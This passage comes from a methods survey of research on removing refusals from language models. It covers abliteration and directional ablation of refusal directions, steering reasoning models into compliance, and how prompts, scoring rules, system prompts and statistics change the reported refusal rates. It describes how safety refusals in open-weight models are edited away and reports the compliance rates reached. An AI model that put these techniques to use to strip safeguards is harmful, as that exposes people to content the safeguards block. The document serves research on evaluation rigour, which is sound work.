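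All of these models are small and share one architecture, so the results don't establish how much variation seeds and settings cause in a 70-billion-parameter model. But they show that seeds and settings can cause this much variation, which makes it harder to interpret studies that measure activations at different tokens and layers in different model families. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which compares the same harmful questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats, measures activations at the fifth-to-last token and layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, but at the last token and layer 16 in Qwen3-8B.

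Questions that the Llama model mostly refused in the open-ended format were about three times as similar to the refusal direction in that format as in multiple choice. In the Qwen model, the difference had the same sign but was much weaker. The choice of token positions is defensible, since Arditi and colleagues' search also selected the fifth-to-last token for Llama-3 8B and the last token for the Qwen models. But Qwen's weaker result could reflect the model, the token position or the small number of refused questions (67). The researchers reasonably treat it as only suggestive.

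### The prompts that define the direction

The search starts from averages over harmful and harmless prompts, so the candidates depend on which prompts a team uses. Most teams use everyday requests as the harmless set. But a request about hacking and a request for a recipe differ in subject as well as in anything related to refusal. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested harmless prompts that cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. Matching the subjects should cancel out that difference and leave a purer refusal direction.

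The result was the opposite of this prediction. On Qwen 3.5 2B, directions from unmatched prompts ended refusals on all ten test prompts at six layers. With directions from topic-matched prompts, the model still refused at least nine of the ten at every layer and strength Petrov reports. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a refusal rate, but the difference between zero and at least nine refusals is too large to attribute to chance.

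Petrov's explanation is less convincing than the result. He argues that matching cancels most of the difference between the two averages, leaving a vector too short for its removal to have any effect. But standard directional ablation scales the vector to length one before removing it, so its original length can't matter. The explanation could hold if his software skips this step, but he doesn't say whether it does. Alternatively, a small difference between averages may be harder to estimate accurately, so the matched vectors could point slightly the wrong way.

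The two conditions also differed in more than their topics. Petrov removed seven directions at a time in the unmatched condition and nine in the matched one, and he doesn't say how many matched prompts he wrote. Many of the "unmatched" prompts overlapped with the harmful subjects, so the experiment compared close matching with loose matching.

Petrov measured how well the directions lined up with the difference between requests the model refused and similar requests it answered. The unmatched directions captured 68.9% of that difference and one version of the matched directions captured 60.2%. One of these two sets hardly worked, even though the figures are close, so a study that compares directions only by their geometry can miss a large difference in how well they work.

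Petrov limits his conclusion to the one model he tested, which has an unusual hybrid architecture that relies mostly on a simplified form of attention. His result still creates a problem for claims about several models. If a team uses the same prompts for every model, a failure may be due to the prompts. If it changes the prompts until each model responds, readers need to know about that additional search.

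Outside refusal, the choice of prompts seems to matter less for whether steering works on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to compute steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. All seven types worked on average and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions, so two teams can both report success on average without having found the same vector. On individual inputs, the vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect.

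### Steering methods in many families

Refusal studies seldom cover many model families with one fixed procedure, so research on other steering methods is a useful guide to how much the choice of settings can matter. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied greatly from one input to another, and that success depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. The second finding offers limited reassurance to researchers who have tested only a few models, because it also comes from very few. Tan, Chanin and colleagues trained their vectors on Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same problem.

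*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods, none of which concerns refusal, on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method uses function vectors, which combine the average outputs of selected attention heads while a model processes examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers then add the vector while the model processes a prompt without examples, and check whether it performs the task. The paper compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's accuracy when the prompt includes five worked examples.

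| Share of five-example accuracy | Model-task pairs that reach it with default settings | With the best settings for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% |

The method reached half of the five-example accuracy in fewer than half of the pairs with default settings, and in about three quarters with the best settings for each pair. Many models would have looked resistant if a study had used only the defaults, but reporting only the best settings would have hidden how much searching it took to find them.

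The search also covered eight choices for the number of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues describe their measurement as optimistic, and they appear to have picked the best combination using the same 50 word pairs that supply the reported score. Some of the improvement over the defaults is therefore probably luck, a problem Arditi and colleagues avoided by using separate test prompts. Even the default scores are somewhat inflated, because they use the best layer for each pair.

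Tuning doesn't work for every model. About a quarter of the pairs failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy under any combination of settings, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Settings hardly mattered for another method, DoLa, which compares a model's early and late layers in an attempt to get more factual answers. Its inventors reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models from seven families and, except with the original Llama and Pythia, saw little or no improvement on most measures, whatever settings they used. The original result was misleading because of the choice of models.

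Refusal may be easier to control than the tasks in this study, since safety training teaches a model to respond in much the same way to very different requests. Arditi and colleagues' success with 13 models is some evidence for this. But they searched for a location in each model, and no one has published results for those 13 models at a default setting.

### Running every defensible combination

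Checking one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. For example, a KL limit that makes no difference with everyday prompts might exclude every good candidate when the prompts are topic-matched. To account for such interactions, researchers can use a multiverse analysis, in which they repeat the analysis under every combination of defensible settings and report all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed this method in psychology in 2016.

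*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied it to mechanistic interpretability, using a standard test in the field and GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers explain how it does this by looking for a circuit, the subset of the model's connections that produces the behaviour. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections to choose from.

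Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to disable a connection, how to measure the result and which prompts to use. He took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run. One search method did not run, which left 15,840 combinations. For each circuit, fixed code produced a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Mahale modelled these statements on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

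To measure disagreement, he used the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations chosen at random lead to different statements. If $N$ combinations produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose 12 of 16 combinations lead to the conclusion that the model has a refusal direction, and the other four lead to the conclusion that it does not. The flip rate is then $1 - (12\times 11 + 4\times 3)/(16\times 15) = 0.40$, so two randomly chosen combinations would disagree 40% of the time.

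In Mahale's grid, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the combinations, attributes the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28.5%, attributes it to late layers. The measure of success had the largest influence, but fixing it lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success would therefore have removed less than a fifth of the disagreement.

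Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones were clearly more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the random ones. This shows that the search does pick up something real about the model, even though the resulting statements vary a lot. When all sizes were combined, the random circuits looked more consistent than the real ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. That figure is misleading because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component of the model and can lead to only one statement.

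The same problem arises in refusal research. A random control is informative only if, at every setting, it removes as many directions as the real intervention and any vector it adds has the same length. Using a single random baseline for the whole study could lead researchers to dismiss a direction that affects refusal or accept one that doesn't.

The 73.2% figure shouldn't be applied to refusal. It comes from a single-author preprint about one small model and one task, and Mahale has registered a replication on a second model but not yet run it. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit under his size rule, and these were spread unevenly, so one of the four measures of success accounts for 52% of the remaining results. Results can also differ more between circuit searches, which select from tens of thousands of connections, while a refusal study often only needs to establish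 whether removing a direction works.

The flip rate also gives every combination of settings equal weight. Researchers tend to copy one another's settings, so the results of two teams would probably conflict less often than those from two combinations picked at random from the grid. But that agreement would come partly from convention, so it wouldn't show that the finding is robust.

### A ratio for sensitivity

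The flip rate suits conclusions that fall into categories. For a number such as the residual refusal rate, Barez and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the difference between the highest and lowest results across settings divided by their mean:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max - \min}{\text{mean}}.$$

A lower value means the result depends less on the settings. The following invented numbers show the share of harmful requests that two models still refuse after the intervention, under five settings.

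| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 | Mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 8% | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Model B | 44% | 46% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 48% | 8/48 = 0.17 |

Both models' refusal rates vary by eight percentage points, but model A looks six times as sensitive because its mean refusal rate is so low. If the researchers had reported compliance instead of refusal from the same data, model A would have a mean of 92% and a sensitivity of 0.09, and model B would have a mean of 52% and a sensitivity of 0.15. Model B would then look more sensitive.

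The ratio also depends on how many settings a team tries. An extra setting can widen the gap between the highest and lowest results but never narrow it, so results from two settings will tend to look more robust than results from 20. The ratio is also unreliable for quantities that can be negative or average close to zero, such as the log-odds scores in Arditi and colleagues' search. Researchers can keep readers from being misled by reporting the lowest, highest and mean results and the number of settings along with the ratio.

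### A small grid for a refusal study

A multiverse analysis of refusal could be far smaller than Mahale's. Researchers already use at least four ways to choose where to extract the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues search every layer and template position for the candidate whose removal has the largest effect. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) uses nearly the same rule but considers only the last token. *EmoRSS* (2026) picks the layer at which a simple classifier best separates refusal from compliance, without testing any intervention at that stage. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes directions at fixed fractions of the model's depth, without searching.

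Two further choices have two published options each. The harmless prompts can be everyday requests or, as in Petrov's experiment, match the harmful ones in topic. Researchers can also sort the prompts by whether they are harmful or, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, by whether the model refused them. Together, these choices give $4 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ combinations for each model. A team would decide in advance what counts as a working direction, test all 16 directions on the same fresh prompts, and compare each one with a random vector of the same length.

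Here are invented results for three models. Each cell shows how many of the four prompt combinations gave a working direction.

| How the location was chosen | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Search of the last token only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Classifier | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fixed depth | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Suppose that model B's successes all occur with everyday requests as the harmless prompts, and that the last-token search succeeds only once in model C, also with everyday requests. A paper that used only a full search and everyday requests would then report a success in all three models, and they would look alike. The grid shows that model A has a working direction under every combination, while model B's result depends entirely on the choice of harmless prompts and model C's depends mostly on searching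 every position.

The claim that a working direction exists holds for all three models, because it requires only one direction in each. The claim that a single procedure works for all three also holds, since a full search with everyday requests finds a working direction in each model. But a claim that such directions are easy to find would be true only of model A.

Researchers need to report the results for each combination as well as the overall flip rate, because similar overall rates can have different causes. The overall rate is 53% for model B and 46% for model C. Fixing the harmless prompts reduces it to 0% for model B, while fixing the way of choosing the location reduces it to 12.5% for model C.

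Most teams should be able to run this grid. Arditi and colleagues report that a full search takes about an hour on a 72-billion-parameter model and less on smaller ones, and the other three methods need fewer tests or none. Adding system prompts, scoring rules and repeated runs to the grid would multiply the work, so a team might run the full grid on a few models and a reduced one on the rest.

A grid of this kind may count the failures of bad methods against good ones. Model B's eight failures, for example, may well have occurred because topic-matched prompts don't produce usable directions, in which case they aren't evidence about the model. Researchers can reasonably leave out a setting if there is evidence against it from other models, but they shouldn't drop it after seeing it fail on the models in the study, because they could explain away any inconvenient result that way. To avoid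 this, Mahale fixed the list of options beforehand and reported the search method that didn't run as a failure, without repairing or replacing it.

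## How prompts and scoring rules change the measured refusal rate

Even a team that runs a full multiverse analysis has to decide, for every combination of settings, whether the model refused, and that decision alone can change whether an edit counts as a success. In his 2025 survey of abliteration tools, Young scored 150 replies from a Qwen2.5-7B model edited to remove refusals in two ways. Phrase matching counted half of the replies as refusals, while a classifier counted none, so the edit worked completely only by the classifier's count.

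### Phrases, harmful content and opening tokens

Arditi and colleagues use three measures for different purposes. Phrase matching searches the whole reply for listed phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm unable to". It takes little compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it ignores everything else in the reply.

The study uses Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta, to classify replies as safe or unsafe. This doesn't measure refusal directly, because a harmless reply counts as safe even if it isn't a refusal.

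The search for directions instead uses the probabilities of a few opening tokens, which vary by model family. Gemma and both Llama families usually begin a refusal with "I cannot", Yi with "I'm sorry", and Qwen with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For Llama-3, the chosen token is "I", which can also open a helpful reply.

### Replies on which the measures disagree

Phrase matching and the harm classifier agree on plain refusals and on plain compliance. They disagree on the other two kinds of reply.

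| | Harmful content | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal phrase** | The model declines, then answers anyway | Plain refusal |
| **No refusal phrase** | Plain compliance | The model corrects the request, or answers a harmless version of it |

In one example from Arditi and colleagues, an edited Qwen 72B said it could not help and then outlined what the user wanted. Phrase matching counts this reply as a refusal, while Llama Guard 2 counts it as unsafe. In another example, an edited Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. That reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful content, but it begins "I'm happy to help!", and the opening-token measure treats the first token, "I", as a sign of refusal in Llama-3.

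Phrase matching understates an edit's effect when the edited model often declines and then answers, and overstates it when the model often gives harmless answers to harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues plot the phrase score and the safety score side by side for every model, so readers can see where the two differ.

### Nine hundred replies scored twice

Young checked 900 replies, 150 from each of six edited models. His phrase list detected no refusal in 72.2% of them, while a classifier that other developers had trained on chat replies detected none in 95.7%.

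His phrase list is broader than the one Arditi and colleagues used. It includes single words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that answers in full but warns that the act is illegal counts as a refusal. The percentages correspond to about 250 replies that the phrase list flagged, and the classifier labeled only 28 of them as refusals.

The classifier has a separate label for disclaimers, which are replies that mention a safety concern or a limitation but still try to answer. Young counts these as non-refusals, which is reasonable, but someone else might count them as refusals. His figures are detailed enough to calculate the refusal rate under that rule, and the last column below shows the result.

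| Edited model | Non-refusals, phrase list | Classifier, disclaimers count as answers | Classifier, disclaimers count as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 85.3% | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79.3% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 76.7% | 99.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 55.3% | 84.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
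| All six | 72.2% | 95.7% | 74.7% |

Llama-3.1 has the highest non-refusal rate by phrase matching but the second lowest by the classifier, while Qwen2.5 has the lowest by phrase matching and the highest by the classifier. If disclaimers count as refusals, the classifier's overall non-refusal rate is close to the phrase-matching rate. This agreement is misleading, because phrase matching then overestimates the rate by 16 points for Llama-3.1 and underestimates it by 27 points for Qwen2.5.

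Young attributes most of the disagreement between the phrase list and the classifier to disclaimers, but disclaimers can explain less than half of it for Qwen2.5. The phrase list flagged 75 of the model's replies, and the classifier labelled only 34 as disclaimers, so the classifier labelled at least 41 of the flagged replies as ordinary answers.

This weakens one of the survey's conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the two models behind Young's claim that some models resist the edit, but its 42 remaining refusals may mostly be answers counted as refusals because they contain a listed word. The check used different prompts, so it does not justify changing the 42 to zero. The large change in the model's other behaviour does not depend on how refusals are scored.

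Young also tried a stricter list without the general safety words. This list gave an overall figure of 96.8%, close to the classifier's 95.7%. However, it flagged only 11 of the 39 replies that the classifier labelled as refusals, and it flagged 18 others that the classifier did not. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, which might not happen with another set of models.

No human read the 900 replies. Young presents the classifier as a cross-check rather than as ground truth, and describes his refusal rates as coarse proxies.

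### Why phrase matching can also miss refusals

In studies that used human readers, phrase matching tended to miss refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels for 200 replies from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 replies from a reasoning model and found that phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals.

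Let $p$ be the true share of refusals, $s$ the share of refusals that a scoring rule catches, and $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The measured refusal rate is then

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Young's list and the list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* both reported a refusal rate of about 28%, although the true rates were far apart. Judged against the classifier, Young's list caught 72% of refusals ($s = 0.72$) and wrongly flagged 26% of other responses ($f = 0.26$), and the true rate was 4%. The list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* caught 56% of refusals ($s = 0.56$) and wrongly flagged 4% of other responses ($f = 0.04$), and the true rate according to the human readers was 47%.

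All the replies in Young's study came from edited models. The classifier found almost no refusals among them, so nearly every phrase-matching error was a false alarm. When a model still refuses often, there are many more refusals for phrase matching to miss. Within a single experiment, phrase matching could therefore understate refusals before an edit and overstate them afterwards, and both errors would make the edit look weaker.

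The values of $s$ and $f$ also depend on how a model writes. If an edit ends every refusal, $p$ is 0 and the measured rate is $f$. In Young's check, $f$ is 50% for Qwen2.5 and between 7% and 14% for Llama-3.1. Those would be the measured refusal rates after a perfect edit of both models, and a reader might well conclude that Qwen2.5 resists the edit. For a model family that refuses indirectly, $s$ would be low, so the measured rate would miss some of the remaining refusals.

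### Judges checked against human readers

Most recent studies replace phrase lists with a model that reads the whole reply, often called a judge. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human ones, but raw agreement can be misleading. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), 86% of the replies in the human check were refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have been right 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

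$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that always says "refusal" gets 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Three studies tested a phrase list and a judge on the same replies. The values for Yang and colleagues are derived from their reported accuracy figures.

| Study | Replies | Phrase list ($\kappa$) | Judge ($\kappa$) |
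|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 401 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The judge did better each time. In the first study, it agreed with the human readers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.81). The result for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is somewhat inflated because it leaves out the 49 replies, out of 450, on which the three annotators disagreed. Including them lowers the judge's agreement with the majority label from 96.3% to 89.5%.

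Those 49 replies are hard to classify because in some the model asks for more information, and in others it states a limitation and then partly helps. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* found the same difficulty, with agreement of 97% on refusals but only 49% on partial refusals. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters reviewed 240 replies, many of them chosen because automatic judges had disagreed. After discussing every difference, they still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the remaining 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times.

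Researchers define refusal differently, so a better judge can't settle whether some replies count as refusals. Under the written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics is a refusal. The same answer would probably count as compliance under the definition in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which excludes replies that attempt the request, even with warnings. That definition also excludes replies saying that a request is impossible, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats requests beyond a model's abilities as one source of refusals.

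Judges are less reliable when they assess harm. *Blind Refusal* (2026) used a judge to classify 200 replies as helping, deflecting or refusing outright, and the judge's agreement with two human reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.93. For its harm assessments, kappa was 0.56 and 0.50, and the judge reported harm more often than the reviewers did.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 made five errors on 97 replies, each time labelling as compliant a reply that both raters considered safe. The paper notes that this makes its results for defences conservative. In a study of an intervention that removes refusals, however, the same error would make the intervention look more effective. ShieldGemma, another judge in the same check, erred the other way and missed ten replies that the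 raters called compliant.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the least favourable audit of automatic judges. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, most of them under jailbreak attacks. An automatic judge had classified all of these replies as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 22%. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample left out the easy cases, including all the plain refusals that the first judge recognised, so these results don't show that judges perform near chance in refusal studies. The more relevant finding is that a judge can be less accurate on replies from models that write differently from those its developers tested it on. A comparison between model families therefore needs human labels from each family.

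Researchers can also check whether their conclusion holds with a different judge. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), which proposes a defence, compared its main judge with three others on the same set of replies to harmful requests. The other judges classified 9% to 15% of the replies differently from the main one. But the compliance rate under the defence was between 1.96% and 2.82% with every judge, so the low rate doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

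### The same edit with and without a system prompt

The system prompt can also change the measured refusal rate, even when the scoring stays the same. Arditi and colleagues saw this when they tested six edited models on HarmBench with and without the models' default system prompts.

| Edited model | Complied, default system prompt | Complied, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
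| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Without system prompts, the edit works on both model families. The Qwen models complied with 76.3% of requests on average and the Llama-2 models with 67.9%. At the smallest size, Llama-2 complied five points more often than Qwen, although with 159 requests that gap could be chance. With the default system prompts, the averages are 80.5% for Qwen and 11.3% for Llama-2, and those results alone would suggest that the edit works on Qwen but mostly fails on Llama-2.

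HarmBench's rules call for the default system prompt, so a team that followed them exactly would have published only the results with that prompt, without hiding anything. Arditi and colleagues deserve credit for reporting results both with and without it, especially because their method looks much worse on Llama-2 with the prompt. The results without the prompt are the better guide to what someone with the weights can do, while the results with it show whether the edit blocks every route to refusal.

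Even an average over several system prompts can mislead. Across the 12 the researchers tried, Llama-2 7B complied with 30.0% of requests and Qwen 7B with 76.7%, but the Llama-2 figure depends heavily on which prompts they chose. Ten of the 12 mention safety or ethics, and the other two are an empty prompt and no prompt at all. More neutral prompts would probably have raised Llama-2's average and changed Qwen's very little. The standard deviations, 23.3 points for Llama-2 and 5.9 for Qwen, are more useful because they show that a single figure describes Qwen fairly well and Llama-2 badly.

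### Models that reason before they answer

Researchers testing reasoning models also choose whether to keep, remove or regenerate the written reasoning. Yang and colleagues steered one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original kept | Yes | 39% |
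| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

A team testing a refusal direction on this model would report a limited effect if it kept the model's original reasoning, but almost complete success if it let the model reason again. The second setup is closer to the standard experiment, in which the model writes everything under the intervention.

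The paper is unclear about how the researchers scored these replies. They name the classifier-based safety score in the methods section, but in the results section they name the refusal score, which is Arditi and colleagues' term for phrase matching. Since phrase matching missed 64% of this model's refusals, the two scores could differ widely. The researchers argue for the classifier in the appendix, so they probably used that. They also tested only one model.

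Whether to score a model's reasoning as well as its answer depends on the claim. Scoring the answer is enough for a claim about what the model finally tells the user. But a model could include harmful material in its reasoning and then decline, and a score based only on the answer would record only the refusal. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the two stages separately. On a sample of 80 items, its two judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, on both reasoning and answers.

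Scoring a model's reasoning together with its final answer creates new errors. A model may write "I cannot" while considering a request and then answer it, and phrase matching over the whole text would count this as a refusal. A judge that reads the whole text might make the opposite mistake, counting harmful reasoning as compliance even though the model went on to refuse. Two studies of the same reasoning model can therefore report different refusal rates only because one of them scored the reasoning. Outside researchers can't score the original reasoning of proprietary models because, as Yang and colleagues note, the developers don't release it unaltered.

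## What one run can and cannot show

Two teams that use the same model, settings and scoring rule can still measure different refusal rates, because several steps of the experiment involve chance. A team that runs the experiment once can't tell how much a second run's result would have differed.

One run can show that an effect exists. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 95% to 1%. The model therefore has a direction whose removal nearly eliminates these refusals, and a failed second attempt wouldn't change that. The same run is much weaker evidence about how large the effect usually is, how reliably the procedure works, or whether it works better on some models than on others.

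### Where chance enters

| Source of variation | Does greedy decoding remove it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | No | Calculate an interval, or test on new prompts |
| Extraction prompts (those used to find the direction) | No | Resample them and recompute the direction |
| Random seed of the search | No | Repeat the search with other seeds |
| Text sampling | Almost entirely | Generate several replies to each prompt |
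| Judge | No | Score the same replies again, and with another judge |

In greedy decoding, a model always writes the most probable next token instead of drawing at random from the likely ones. Arditi and colleagues used it throughout, so anyone who repeats their experiment with the same prompts should get nearly the same replies. But they drew their 128 harmful extraction prompts at random from larger collections. Another draw would have given a slightly different direction and perhaps a different refusal rate, which would have been just as repeatable under greedy decoding.

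Fixing a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, has the same limitation. Young set his to 42, which helps others reproduce his results, but someone would have to change the seed to learn how much the results depend on chance. The seed matters here because the tool behind his refusal counts tries 50 settings for each model and chooses them partly at random. Arditi and colleagues' search has no such seed because it tests every candidate. Seeds had only a small effect in Mahale's multiverse analysis, but it examined circuits in one small model.

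Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured variation from text sampling and judging in four unedited chat models. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens; at 0, it always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts for which the label changed at least once across the five seeds.

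| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some labels changed even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes this to the judge and to tiny rounding differences in graphics processors, which can occasionally change which token is most probable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes. Across all 20 replies from Llama-3.1-8B, labels changed on 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another.

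These percentages make refusal rates look less stable than they are. A prompt counts as changed if a single reply moves from refusal to partial answer, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single greedy reply received the same label as repeated sampling 98.7% of the time. Much of the instability also comes from requests for copyrighted text. For 89.3% of these requests, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies, compared with about 20% of requests about hacking or misinformation. Arditi and colleagues left copyright requests out of their HarmBench prompts, which probably made their refusal rates steadier.

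### When the error bar shrinks to zero

The error bars in Arditi and colleagues' main charts show the standard error, a measure of how much a rate would typically vary from one random set of test prompts to another. If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points when the model refuses half of them. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. This interval works well for rates near 50% but badly near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is better.

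| Refusals per 100 prompts | Standard error (points) | Interval from the standard error | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 16 | 3.7 | 8.8% to 23.2% | 10.1% to 24.4% |
| 54 | 5.0 | 44.2% to 63.8% | 44.3% to 63.4% |

At zero refusals, the standard error is also zero, as if 100 prompts had proved that the model never refuses. The formula goes wrong because it uses the measured rate in place of the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate $\pi$ that could plausibly have produced the measured rate:

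$$|p-\pi| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0$ and $n = 100$, the largest such rate is $1.96^2/(100 + 1.96^2)$, or about 3.7%.

In Arditi and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3 8B refused 1% of harmful prompts after ablation and 0% after further training on examples of compliance. If both figures come from 100 prompts, their Wilson intervals largely overlap, so the results don't show that the further training removes more refusals.

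A bootstrap interval can understate uncertainty when every result is the same. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the original one, each of the same size, with some items repeated and others left out. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that complied with none of 420 harmful prompts. Their interval from 1,000 bootstrap resamples runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, because no resample could include a compliant response. A Wilson interval would reach 0.9%.

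These intervals account for the choice of test prompts and, if the model samples its text, the random variation in its single reply to each prompt. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 prompts, never refuses 10, and refuses the other 10 half the time. Rerunning the same 100 prompts would typically move the refusal rate by about 1.6 points. The standard error is 3.6 points because it also allows for different prompts. A team that estimated its uncertainty only from such reruns would understate it by more than half.

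Neither interval includes variation from anything the team kept fixed. For Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-2 7B, the standard error from 159 test requests is about 3.6 points, but the standard deviation of compliance across system prompts was 23.3 points. An error bar based only on the test requests would therefore have left out most of the variation.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

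In Young's 2025 survey, the two edited models that refused most often were StableLM-2-12B, with 54 refusals per 100 prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 42. If the two counts came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times0.46}{100}+\frac{0.42\times0.58}{100}}\approx 0.070,$$

or 7 points. The 95% interval would run from about −2 to 26 points, so the data wouldn't show which model refuses more.

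But Young describes one set of 100 harmful prompts for all the models, and this formula ignores that. Some requests are more likely than others to make any model refuse, so two models will tend to refuse many of the same prompts. Those prompts contribute nothing to the difference between the models. A paired test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If $b$ is the number that only the first model refuses and $c$ the number that only the second refuses, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

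$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The table shows four ways in which the same totals, 54 and 42, could have come about.

| Both refuse | Only StableLM refuses | Only Qwen refuses | Standard error (points) | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 35 | 19 | 7 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 23 | 31 | 19 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 54 | 42 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

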